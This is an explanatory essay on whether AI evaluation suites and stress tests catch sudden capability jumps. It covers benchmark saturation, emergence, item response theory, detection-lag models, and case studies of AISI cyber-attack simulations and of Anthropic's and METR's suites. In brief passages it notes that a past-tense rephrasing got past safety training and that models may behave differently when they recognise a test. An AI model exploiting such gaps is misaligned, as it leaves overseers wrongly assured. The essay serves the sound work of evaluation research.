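# How well AI evaluation suites and stress tests cover sudden capability jumps

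## Evaluation suites, stress tests and what it means to cover a jump

Before a company releases a new AI model, it runs the model through many tests. An evaluation suite is a fixed collection of such tests, used to judge what a model can do or how it behaves. Test writers draw mostly on the tasks earlier models failed, the incidents those models caused, and the misuse experts had already imagined. This is reasonable as long as each model resembles the one before it. It is less obviously reasonable if a new model makes a capability jump, meaning a gain well above what the earlier trend predicted, because nobody wrote the tests with such a model in mind.

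Much of a typical suite consists of benchmarks, which are standardised tests that score every model on the same set of tasks. One of the best known is GPQA, a collection of graduate-level science questions. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), a newsletter from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists the usual features as text-only tasks, easily graded answers, and problems that expert humans can do in several hours. Other tests are closer to ordinary work. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes a set of 170 research and software engineering tasks, ranging from bug fixes that take a few minutes to features that take a human programmer days. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum,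 an industry body, also counts some tests that are not benchmarks. These include red-teaming, in which people or automated systems attack a model to find weaknesses; safeguard evaluations, which test the protections around a model; and uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps a person with a task.

Developers run most of these tests on their own models. Government bodies such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, academic groups, and independent organisations such as METR and Epoch AI run others. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* judges these outside efforts too fragmented and short of resources for the pace of development. The leading companies also have internal systems more capable than any available to the public, so outside evaluators often encounter a capability later than the developer does.

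Developers use evaluation results to decide what safeguards a model needs. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated a Frontier AI Safety Framework that year, which sets out what the developer will do if a model reaches a given level of capability. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, as Bengio and colleagues summarise it, a model at the "High" level requires safeguards and security controls, and at the "Critical" level the company must halt further development until its protections meet a stricter standard. Most such commitments are voluntary. They also take effect only when a test shows that a model has reached the specified level, so if the tests miss a jump, a developer can follow its framework in good faith and still not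 apply the protections it requires.

### Two things called a stress test

A stress test examines a model, institution or policy under harsher conditions than people expect. In AI, the term covers two quite different activities.

One kind of stress test puts the model itself under hard conditions, commonly through red-teaming. Unlike a benchmark, which puts the same questions to every model, a red team can design inputs for a particular system and look for its worst behaviour. Researchers have got past a model's safety training simply by putting a harmful request in the past tense. The results depend heavily on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they run and which tools the model can use. As Bengio and colleagues state explicitly, a team that finds nothing has therefore not shown that the risk is low.

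The other activity asks whether an institution or a policy would withstand a hypothetical future, and it need not involve running a model. This sense of "stress test" comes from bank supervision. In the early 1990s, large banks began testing whether they could survive a market crash or a recession, and from 2007 their supervisors started to run such exercises themselves. In January 2026 a committee of British MPs said that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority should run AI-specific stress tests of financial firms, according to The Independent's *UK financial system 'may not be prepared enough for major AI-related incidents'*. CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* summarises the Bank's reply in April, which said that it was already running scenario analysis and simulations, with attention to "herding", where AI trading agents all sell at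 once and deepen a fall in prices. By November the Bank had planned to include a scenario with frontier AI, the most capable generation of models, in its 2027 test of cyber and operational resilience, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The test will look at how firms and the wider sector respond and restore their services.

Universities provide a smaller case that already has results. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (Poudyal, 2026) tested the public rules of five universities in Western Australia against 15 scenarios, for 75 cases in total. Each activity appeared at three levels: AI assists a person who stays in charge, a person delegates a bounded task to it, or it acts on its own with little review. For each case, Poudyal asked whether the documents led to an accountable decision, with a named authority, criteria and a usable procedure.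 They did so in 16 of 25 cases of assistance, 4 of 25 cases of delegation and none of the 25 cases of autonomous action. Poudyal coded all the cases alone and looked only at published documents, so the figures are weak evidence of how a university would cope in practice. The decline is still informative, because the universities had written their rules for AI as a tool that a student might use in an assignment, and the rules led to accountable decisions less often as the hypothetical systems became less like that tool.

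The two kinds of stress test are connected through the people who write the scenarios. Poudyal based each scenario on evidence of present or emerging capability, which is good practice because it helps keep the scenarios realistic. But much of that evidence comes from tests of existing models, so if those tests have missed something, the scenario writer is likely to miss it too.

### Scenario sets, tail events, regime changes and coverage

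A scenario set is all the hypothetical situations that one stress test uses. For example, a school that rehearses for a fire in the kitchen, a fire in the laboratory and a blocked staircase has a scenario set of three. Including a scenario does not imply that it is likely. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) drew up four scenarios for AI in 2030, which Bengio and colleagues reproduce: progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent rapid pace, or accelerates until AI systems match or surpass humans at cognitive work. The OECD considers all four plausible, and experts disagree about which is most likely.

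A tail event is an outcome that is rare under the usual distribution and has large consequences, such as a storm that tops a sea wall after eighty quiet winters. A regime change is a change in the process that produces the data, so that past data mislead about the future. If a new bypass takes traffic away from a village shop, the owner's ten years of sales records are still accurate, but they no longer predict her sales well.

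People easily confuse the two because both come as a surprise. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a forecasting contest that the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran in mid-2021. Forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The best model scored 50.3%. That was far out in the tail of their forecasts, although a benchmark score does no damage by itself. The result may also not have been a rare event. Steinhardt made his own forecast for the following year, and the next MATH result, 69.6%, fell at his 41st percentile, close to the middle of his forecast. This pattern fits a 2021 forecast that had the wrong distribution better than it fits a rare draw from the right one, though two years of results cannot settle the question.

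A clearer example of a regime change comes from estimating a model's ability by comparing transcripts of its work with another model's. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) finds that this pairwise method generally carries over well to more capable models, and that it is the only protocol in the study whose error does not grow with the capability gap. But judges that predate reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, underestimated the mathematical ability of the reasoning models of early 2025. The paper attributes this to a change in the relationship between how a transcript looks and how able the model is.

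Coverage is the share of important outcomes that a suite or scenario set represents, weighted by either probability or harm. The choice of weighting can make a large difference. Suppose a town suffers 90 burst pipes at £2,000 each and 10 floods at £60,000 each. A home insurance policy that includes burst pipes but excludes floods would cover 90% of the events but only 23% of the losses (£180,000 of £780,000). An insurer can count past claims, but nobody has a full list of possible outcomes for AI, so any coverage figure depends on a judgement about what belongs on that list.

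### Two scales for measuring progress

To say that a gain is unusually large, one needs a scale that outlasts any single test. Two are in common use.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score per model, which Epoch AI estimates by placing many benchmarks on a common scale. The size of a point depends on the statistical model used to estimate it. Estimates of this kind are reliable only when many models have been tested on benchmarks that overlap in time, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes of its own version of such a scale.

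A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled human would need. It depends heavily on that rate. For the best models of 2025, Bengio and colleagues give about 2.5 hours at 50% success but only 20 to 30 minutes at 80%.

### Four ways to miss a jump

People write an evaluation suite or scenario set with the knowledge they have at the time. The question is how much of what matters about a later model's capability jump, measured by probability and by harm, falls outside what they wrote. A suite can miss what matters in four ways.

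An evaluation suite may miss a jump because its tasks are too easy. If one model answers 96 questions out of 100 correctly and its successor answers 99, the successor may be slightly better or enormously better, and the scores don't show which. GPQA remained useful for a long time, but by May 2026 Epoch AI considered it clearly saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to separate strong models. Epoch AI also called the whole approach to building such benchmarks obsolete.

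Testers may run the suite too rarely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' safety documents, gave one developer 10% for the frequency of its evaluations. The developer had promised to test again when a model showed meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. The objection is that testing then depends on someone first noticing the jump, by which time it may be larger than the planned safeguards can handle.

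A test sample may be too small to reveal rare behavior. If a model does something dangerous in one attempt out of a thousand, a test of 100 attempts will miss it about 90% of the time. Real use involves far more attempts than any laboratory test. In a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, cited by Bengio and colleagues, models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers.

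Finally, the test scenarios may omit the relevant case. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists tests that omit the relevant ability, tests that cover too narrow a range of conditions, and tests that examine components separately when the consequential behaviour comes from combining them. Conditions can matter even for arithmetic. Models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, but a suite that prompted only for the answer would still have recorded poor performance.

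Each of these faults needs its own repair. Running an easy benchmark a thousand more times does not make it harder, and an excellent benchmark still leaves a year between measurements if testers use it only once a year. Testing can also fail in ways that are not on this list. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, which can hide a capability whether it grew suddenly or slowly. Decision-makers may also receive an accurate result but put other priorities first.

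### The case for smooth progress

Some researchers think jumps deserve less attention. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) argues that capability has improved predictably with computation and training data for six years, and that the trend is "steady rather than sudden", so institutions can plan for it. If so, recent models are a good guide to the next ones, and a suite based on them needs regular extension more than exotic scenarios. Scaling laws, the observed relationships between a model's size, training computation and performance, are solid evidence for this view. They have held across six orders of magnitude of model size.

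The regularities concern technical measures of performance, however, and a safety decision usually depends on one particular ability. Bengio and colleagues say that specific capabilities can emerge unpredictably even while overall performance rises steadily, and that researchers disagree about how unpredictable these leaps are. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* calls the trend uneven across tasks and acknowledges the dispute over whether abilities appear suddenly or only seem to because of how people measure them. It recommends retesting any finding that "agents cannot do this" on each new model.

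Even when progress is smooth, a developer who tests too rarely can be caught out. Over the six years to 2025, the time horizon at 80% success doubled roughly every seven months. If the 50% horizon grows at the same rate from 2.5 hours, it reaches about 8.2 hours a year later. A developer who tested annually and set the danger level at eight hours, a full working day, would find one model at less than a third of that level and the next one past it. This is a threshold crossing, the moment when a capability passes a level that matters for harm, and it can happen without a jump. Someone who knew the trend could have predicted it, as defenders of smooth progress argue. Their argument depends on the trend holding for the ability in question, and on tests that are hard enough and frequent enough to track it.

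## What counts as a sudden capability jump

People use "jump" for three different events, and a tester needs to know which one has happened because each implies something different about the next model. A developer who tests once a year and finds the new model well past the danger level would probably say that capability had jumped, which is fair in everyday speech but doesn't identify which of the three happened.

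Imagine a scale on which the best model scores 100, 110 and 120 in three successive years, and suppose that serious harm becomes possible at 135. The next three years could go like this:

| | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trend continues | 130 | 140 | 150 |
| One-off gain | 150 | 160 | 170 |
| Lasting change of slope | 150 | 180 | 210 |

If the trend continues, the model passes 135 in year 5, a threshold crossing like the one that surprised the annual tester. If the year 4 model scores 20 points above the trend and progress then returns to its old pace from that higher level, the gain is a capability jump in the strict sense. If the yearly gain rises from 10 points to 30 and stays there, the change is a trend break, the statistical sign of a regime change.

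In year 4, the one-off gain and the change of slope look identical. A tester who assumed a one-off gain would plan for a score of 160 in year 5, but if the slope had changed, the model would score 180.

### Measuring a jump in years of earlier progress

To say how far a gain lies above the trend, one needs a unit that works for any scale. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, counts in years of earlier progress. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the procedure. Researchers take the last known value, add the progress that the old trend would have brought since then, and compare the result with what actually happened:

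size of the discontinuity in years = (new value − predicted value) ÷ yearly rate of earlier progress

Suppose a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, so the trend predicts 610 today. If a new invention raises it to 800, the surplus is 190 units, or 95 years of progress at the old rate. On the imaginary scale above, a surplus of 20 points at 10 points a year is only two years of progress. For a quantity that grows exponentially, the surplus is counted in doublings. A value four times higher than predicted is two doublings ahead, which is 14 months early if each doubling takes seven months.

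AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is worth 10 to 100 years of progress at the previous rate, and large if it is worth at least 100. It also considers whether the discontinuity is robust, meaning that a researcher judges the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to be a plain departure from it, since a point off the trend line is unsurprising when the data are sparse or erratic.

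Whether an advance counts as a sudden jump can depend heavily on the curve fitted to earlier progress. One measure of the tonnage of Royal Navy ships from 1637 to 1876 has eleven moderate discontinuities if progress was linear or exponential, but none if it was hyperbolic, bending upwards ever more steeply. The choice of metric matters just as much. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per unit of weight, but it is unclear whether they were an advance in energy per unit of cost.

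AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, revised until 2020) applied the measure to 38 trends in the history of technology. Twenty of the trends had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, and 15 had one of a century or more. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, for example, put the speed of messages 2,085 years ahead of its earlier trend. But only ten events produced a discontinuity that was both large and robust. The researchers also looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat their figures as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are.

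The two AI cases were AlexNet, an image-recognition system that entered a well-known competition in 2012, and the rating of the best chess program between 1984 and 2018. Neither had a jump of ten years or more, but this is weak evidence of smooth progress because ten years is too high a bar in such a fast field. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, ten years of progress is about 17 doublings, or a more than hundred-thousand-fold increase. A model could have a time horizon a hundred times longer than predicted and still not count as a moderate discontinuity. The formula is useful for AI, but its cut-offs need to be in months.

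The formula also suits historians better than safety testers because it subtracts the time that has passed. If a metric stands still for a century and then makes up all the expected progress at once, its discontinuity is zero, even though the people who must deal with the new capability would experience it as sudden.

In several of the historical cases, a one-off gain coincided with a change in the rate of progress. The British jet Fairey Delta 2 set an airspeed record in 1956 that was 19 years ahead of the trend, and the record's yearly growth then rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour. A superconducting material of 1987 was 140 years ahead, and progress afterwards was about 14 times as fast as before. AI Impacts generally waits for two discontinuities in a row before it treats faster progress as the new trend. This is a sensible guard against noise, but an AI tester who follows the same rule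 won't change the expected trend until another model has arrived.

### The emergence dispute

All of this assumes a trend that a jump departs from, but some tasks seem to have none, because models score no better than chance for a long time and then begin to improve. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it.

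They argue that on certain tasks, models perform at about the level of random guessing across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then rise well above chance beyond some scale. Flat performance doesn't show where the rise will begin, so nobody can predict the ability by extrapolating from smaller models.

Versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion. Even the largest GPT-3 scored no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning. Its developers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause, and they suggested a different design. About two years later, Google's PaLM beat chance with much the same kind of design and 540 billion parameters, which showed that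 the developers' explanation, though reasonable, was wrong.

In the best-known reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue that gradual improvement can look sudden because of how it is measured. They assume that a model's error on each token (a word or piece of a word) falls smoothly as the model grows, but researchers often score answers in a way that distorts this improvement. Under exact matching, an answer gets no credit unless every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and the answer has L tokens, the chance of a fully correct answer is roughly p^L. For a long answer, this stays near zero while p improves a great deal, then climbs steeply. A short test also cannot distinguish a very low success rate from zero.

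The paper backs this up with three kinds of evidence. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting wrong digits, the sharp rise became a smooth one. When they generated many more test questions, even the smallest models scored slightly better than chance. They also reviewed the emergent abilities that others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 benchmarks, and found that more than 92% appeared under two metrics. These were exact matching and a multiple-choice grade that gives full marks if the right answer is the option the model rates most probable, and no credit otherwise.

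Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact matching could disguise gradual improvement. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that models were assigning more probability to the right answers even while their scores stayed flat. But they did not think that missing partial credit could be the whole explanation, since abilities also emerged on classification tasks, which don't require long answers. They also could not use the hidden improvement to predict when the scores would rise.

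Safety testers need to find a smooth measure in advance for each ability that matters, and to know what value of it corresponds to a useful skill. Learning afterwards that such a measure existed helps them little. Schaeffer and colleagues showed only that smooth measures exist for several tasks.

### What later experiments found

Both papers studied models that are far behind current ones. Since 2024, researchers have mostly examined how much emergence remains under careful measurement.

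Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token of its training text. They trained about 30 models of very different sizes on the same mixture of text. On eight of twelve datasets, scores improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematical word problems, models of every size scored no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually.

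On the exam questions, the threshold remained even with smoother metrics. The Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make emergence disappear, improved before the threshold, but only toward the value a model gets by giving all four options equal probability. The early improvement therefore reflected no knowledge of the answers. Du and colleagues' result looks more like a change of slope than a vertical jump. Their threshold loss of 2.2 does not apply to other models, because loss depends on the training text and on how a developer divides it into tokens.

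A threshold is useful to forecasters only if they can locate it in advance. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) shows a way to do this for some tasks. The researchers took models that still scored at chance on a task and finetuned them, which means training them further on examples of the task. The ability then appeared in weaker models than it did without finetuning, and the more examples they used, the weaker the model could be. They fitted a curve to this relationship and extended it to predict when the ability would appear in models that see only a few examples in the prompt. In some cases, this predicted the point of emergence using models trained with a quarter of the computation needed to reach it.

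Finetuning a model on a task gives developers more warning time, but only if somebody has already thought of that task. The method can help predict when models will gain an ability on the list, but it doesn't show whether the list is missing any abilities.

Some of the unpredictability seems to come from luck in training. Each training run starts from random values, set by a number called a seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used hundreds of seeds to train small models to add long numbers, then tested them on numbers longer than any in training. At many sizes, the models split into two groups, depending on whether they had learned the general method. As size increased, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. The two groups also appeared under a continuous metric, so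 they were not created by the scoring.

Researchers usually plot only one training run at each model size, which can make a change look more sudden than it is. Suppose 30% of runs learn an ability at one size and 80% learn it at the next. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 56% chance (0.7 × 0.8) of finding the ability absent in the smaller model and present in the larger one. That looks like a rise from 0% to 100%, but the share of runs that learn the ability rose by only 50 percentage points.

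*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that chance played a similar role in a family of complete, though small, language models. The study compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, while all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes did, and earlier on average. The change coincided with new attention patterns, which determine the earlier tokens a model draws on when it predicts the next one. When the researchers copied these patterns into a version of the model saved just before the change, most of the ability appeared. This is hard to explain as an effect of scoring, because it identifies a change inside the model.

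If abilities have internal causes, watching for those causes might give advance warning. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 tiny models and tracked a component that usually forms before a certain copying ability. The component's appearance predicted when each model would gain the ability, with a median warning of 975 training steps, or about 15% of the run, compared with 50 steps for a rule based on training loss. But when Howe designed an artificial language in which the component was useful for another reason, this method gave a false alarm in all ten runs where the ability could not form. Requiring a behavioural signal at the same time removed the false alarms. The study is weak evidence about frontier systems because it is a single-author preprint about very small models whose mechanism researchers already understood.

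The same reservation applies, less strongly, to most of this research. Nobody can afford to train a frontier model from hundreds of seeds. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) notes that experiments on small models cannot by themselves establish whether their results hold for large ones, and that somebody has to check at the larger scale. Still, the 2023 argument now looks right about many published jumps but too broad as a general rule, because some sharp rises remain under a better metric.

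### A task with thirty steps

Even where the metric argument is correct, it is less reassuring than it seems. All-or-nothing scoring tracks a model's progress poorly, but it may be the right way to measure risk, because some harms are possible only if a model gets every step of a task right.

If a model must get all 30 steps of a task right, and its chance of success is the same at each step and independent of the other steps, then its chance of completing the task is its per-step accuracy raised to the power of 30.

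| Per-step accuracy | Average steps right, out of 30 | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 27.0 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 28.5 | 21% |
| 0.98 | 29.4 | 55% |
| 0.99 | 29.7 | 74% |

Across the four models, from the top row to the bottom, the average number of correct steps rises by a tenth, while the chance of completing the task rises about seventeenfold. If only the completed task causes harm, the risk follows the right-hand column. The danger can therefore increase suddenly even if, as Schaeffer and colleagues argue, nothing abrupt happened inside the model.

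Because per-step accuracy improves smoothly, a tester who measures it can anticipate a jump in completed tasks. If accuracy had risen from 0.90 to 0.95 and the tester expected it to reach 0.98, they could calculate that completions would go from rare to more common than failures.

That calculation depends on the steps being independent and equally hard, which real steps seldom are. A model that notices and corrects its mistakes will finish more often than the formula predicts. A single difficult step can make a model finish less often than predicted. If a model always manages 29 steps and never the remaining one, its average is 29 out of 30 and its completion rate is zero. Once a later model learns the missing step, the average rises by only one step, but the completion rate jumps to 100%, which could not have been predicted from the earlier average.

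### Half the steps and none of the completions

A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how hard it can be to tell these possibilities apart. AISI built a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate computer network that would take a human about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives the results for two Anthropic models as of April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 on average and finished the whole simulation in 3 of its 10 attempts. It was the first model to finish, which implies that Opus 4.6 never had.

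Mythos Preview completed 38% more steps on average, and the share of attempts that finished rose from zero to almost a third. A rough calculation shows how much of this a smooth improvement could explain. Suppose each attempt goes through the steps in order and ends at the first failure, with the same chance of success at every step. An average of 16 steps then implies a per-step success rate of about 95.3%, and an average of 22 implies about 97.6%. We can use those rates to calculate how often each model should finish.

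| Model | Average steps, out of 32 | Completions expected in 10 attempts | Actual completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | about 2 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | about 5 | 3 |

A gain of little more than two percentage points per step would thus be enough to double the completion rate. Both models finished less often than the calculation predicts, which may mean that some of the later steps are harder than the rest. It may also be bad luck. A model with Opus 4.6's expected rate would fail to finish in all ten attempts about 9% of the time. Ten attempts per model are too few to show whether Mythos Preview got past a particular obstacle or was simply a little more reliable throughout. (Whether it also broke the overall trend is a separate matter, which AISI considered unclear in May.)

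A tester who recorded only completions would have seen zero for every model before Mythos Preview. Average progress would have shown that Opus 4.6 could already do half of the task. That is a useful warning, though it doesn't predict when a model will manage the other half. Reporting both measures makes sense.

The simulation was also easier than a real attack on a careful organisation, because it had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access. However, the model's results were still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, so a higher limit would probably have raised its scores.

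In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete AISI's second simulation, which was built around industrial equipment. It got stuck in the sections that dealt with ordinary computers, so the failure was little evidence of its skill with industrial equipment. Soon afterwards, AISI received a newer version of the same model. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, this version finished the 32-step simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10. A tester who examined each model only at launch would have missed this improvement, because it came from a later version of the same model. Models had now completed all of AISI's simulations of this kind.

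## Why tests built on recent models run out of range

A test's headroom is the distance between the best current score and the highest level the test can measure. AISI's two attack simulations still had some headroom in May 2026, because even the best model did not finish them on every attempt. If a successor finished both every time, no headroom would remain, and nobody could tell from its results whether it had barely finished them or could have done something far harder.

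Any suite can reach this point if its authors work from recent models. The argument for expecting it has three premises:

1. Test writers choose tasks that current models partly fail, because a task that every model passes or every model fails is no help in comparing them.
2. An attempt at a task reveals much about a model only if the model's ability is close to the task's difficulty.
3. The next model may be well above the hardest tasks in the suite.

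If all this is true, testers can notice a capability jump and still be unable to measure it.

Test writers choose tasks that separate recent models, and they have good reasons to. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on the safety and capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview, omits biology tests that an earlier model had already saturated. It also drops research tasks with a maximum score, because they no longer separated recent models. Very difficult tasks are unattractive because every current model scores zero on them, so a test writer may wait a long time for a useful result and can't easily tell a hard task from a broken one. Broken tasks are common. When METR (2026) revised the 170 tasks behind its time horizon estimates in January, it changed 53 and removed another 15, mostly because of confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that a model could exploit.

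### How much one attempt can reveal

The claim that a task is informative only near its own difficulty comes from item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that also underlies the ECI. In its simplest form, the theory gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty, both on the same scale, and assumes that the chance of success is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

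On the item-response curve, a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. Ability and difficulty are measured in logits, and each additional logit of ability multiplies the model's odds of success by about 2.7.

Statisticians calculate how much information an attempt gives about ability by dividing the square of the curve's slope by the variance of the result. An attempt is more informative when a small difference in ability changes the score a lot (a steep slope) and luck changes it little (a low variance). On this curve, the slope and the variance both equal P(1 − P), so the information does too.

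| Model's ability above the task's difficulty | Chance of success | Information per attempt | Tasks needed to match 100 at the model's own level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 logits | 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 1 logit | 73% | 0.197 | 127 |
| 3 logits | 95% | 0.045 | 553 |
| 5 logits | 99.3% | 0.007 | 3,760 |

A gain of two logits in ability raises a model's success rate from 50% to 88% if its ability starts equal to the tasks' difficulty, but only from 95% to 99% if it starts three logits higher. A few grading errors can hide all of the smaller gain. Anthropic had to correct its earlier scores on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, after finding that the grader had marked successful answers as wrong.

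A perfect score is even worse, because it puts no upper limit on the model's ability. On 100 tasks of equal difficulty, a model whose ability is five logits above that difficulty has about a 51% chance of getting everything right, and a model seven logits above has about a 91% chance. The better model's odds of success on any one task are about seven times as high, but the two models will often get the same score.

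Real suites mix easy and hard tasks, which helps them stay in range. Suppose a suite has 100 tasks, with 20 at each of five difficulty levels: two logits below the current model's level, one below, equal to it, one above, and two above. If the next model is four logits better than the current one, it will fail about four tasks, and the estimate of its ability will be about twice as uncertain as the current model's. About 60% of the information will come from the 20 hardest tasks. A suite's range therefore depends on how many tasks it has near the top, and adding easy ones barely extends it.

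The curve is a simplification, since it assumes that every model finds the same tasks hard. In an Anthropic test, models had to turn known Firefox browser crashes into working attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better after the company removed the two most exploitable bugs, which should have made the test harder. Apparently the model had been spending its effort on those two bugs, which looked promising but which it couldn't exploit.

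METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's time horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third of the tasks, always failed at about a third, and got mixed results on the rest. Repeating a task that the model always passes adds no information, so a suite whose average difficulty matches the model's ability may have fewer informative tasks than it seems to.

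### What thin testing does near a danger level

The item-response curve describes how precisely testers can measure ability. A developer also needs to know how likely testers are to miss a dangerous AI system. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a theoretical model of this, which places danger on a single scale from 0 to 10. Each AI system has a true level of danger that testers cannot see, and they estimate it as the highest level at which any test detects danger. Tests above the true level always come out negative, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

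The sensitivity of a suite at a given level is the rate at which its tests detect danger there. If sensitivity is r over a stretch of the scale of length L, the chance of detecting nothing in that stretch is e^(−rL). Bias is the gap between the average estimate and the true level. For example, with an even sensitivity of 0.5, the estimate is about two levels too low on average. Detection lag is how far danger has risen past a chosen threshold when a test first detects the crossing.

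In Bova and colleagues' main example, the danger threshold is level 5. When the less sensitive of their two hypothetical suites covers the whole scale evenly, it misses the crossing just under 10% of the time, and the expected lag is 1.5 levels. They then let sensitivity fall to 0.1 above level 6, as if nobody had the resources to write harder tests. The chance of missing the crossing rises to 40%, and the expected lag when the testers do detect it is 1.27 levels.

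Both results fit a sensitivity of 0.5 below level 6. With that value, the suite's sensitivity past the threshold is 0.5 for one level and 0.1 for four levels. The exponent is 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.9, and e^−0.9 is about 0.41.

The average lag gets shorter even though the testing gets worse, because testers now completely miss many of the crossings they would have caught late, and these drop out of the average. An organisation that judged its tests by how promptly they had caught past problems could easily conclude that the tests had improved.

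The more sensitive suite, with four times the sensitivity below level 6, misses the crossing about 10% of the time, with a lag of just under half a level. It has only one level of good testing beyond the threshold, but that is usually enough. If the threshold moves above the point where sensitivity drops, the suite loses its advantage and both suites miss the crossing more than 80% of the time, because excellent tests at lower levels don't make up for poor ones above the threshold.

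A similar calculation shows how an estimate can stay too low. When the true level has reached 10, there is about a 67% chance (e^−0.4) that no test above level 6 has detected anything, in which case the testers still believe that the system is at level 6 or below. If they write their next tests close to that estimate, they start from a figure that is too low. Bova and colleagues find that the bias keeps growing when testers put limited resources only into tests near the current frontier. If testers instead put everything into tests beyond the danger threshold, they see little until late and then have to revise their estimate sharply upwards. The paper recommends dividing the budget between the two.

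The authors chose the sensitivities for illustration, so none of these probabilities is an estimate for a real suite. They examined published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, but could not work out the sensitivities those tests implied. They also left out false alarms and put every kind of danger on a single scale. Their model is most useful for showing that a suite with high average quality can still have a high chance of missing a crossing.

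### Two suites that ran short

The remaining premise is that the next model's capabilities may exceed the range the suite can measure. In 2026, this happened at two organisations that take testing seriously.

Anthropic had been using a set of automated tasks to rule out that a model could automate AI research, which the company defines roughly as replacing its research staff or doubling the pace of AI progress. If a model fails the tasks, it lacks this capability or something necessary for it, but passing them doesn't show whether it has the capability. The tasks included speeding up code for AI chips, training a language model faster and forecasting a series of numbers, with thresholds that represented 4, 8 or 40 hours of skilled human work. Mythos Preview passed every four-hour and eight-hour threshold and two of the three 40-hour thresholds, so the suite no longer provided evidence that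 the model lacked the capability.

Anthropic then had to rely on evidence it describes as more uncertain: performance trends, which are noisy and look backwards, and reports from its own staff, which are subjective. It concluded that Mythos Preview could not automate AI research mainly because employees used the model every day and it didn't seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. In a survey of 18 people, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic says it is less confident in its conclusion than it was for any earlier model.

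The company's general measure of ability had the same weakness. This measure is its own version of the ECI, based on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, which it also uses to check whether progress has sped up. Most of those benchmarks were below Mythos Preview's level, and few were close enough to that level in difficulty to pin down the model's score, so the score was more uncertain, as the item-response curve predicts.

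METR's case shows more directly how much a few hard tasks can matter. METR fits a similar curve to find a model's time horizon, using task length instead of difficulty, so it needs tasks about as long as the horizon. In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. With the new suite, the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. METR also changed its testing software, but that made little difference, so most of the gain in precision probably came from the additional long tasks.

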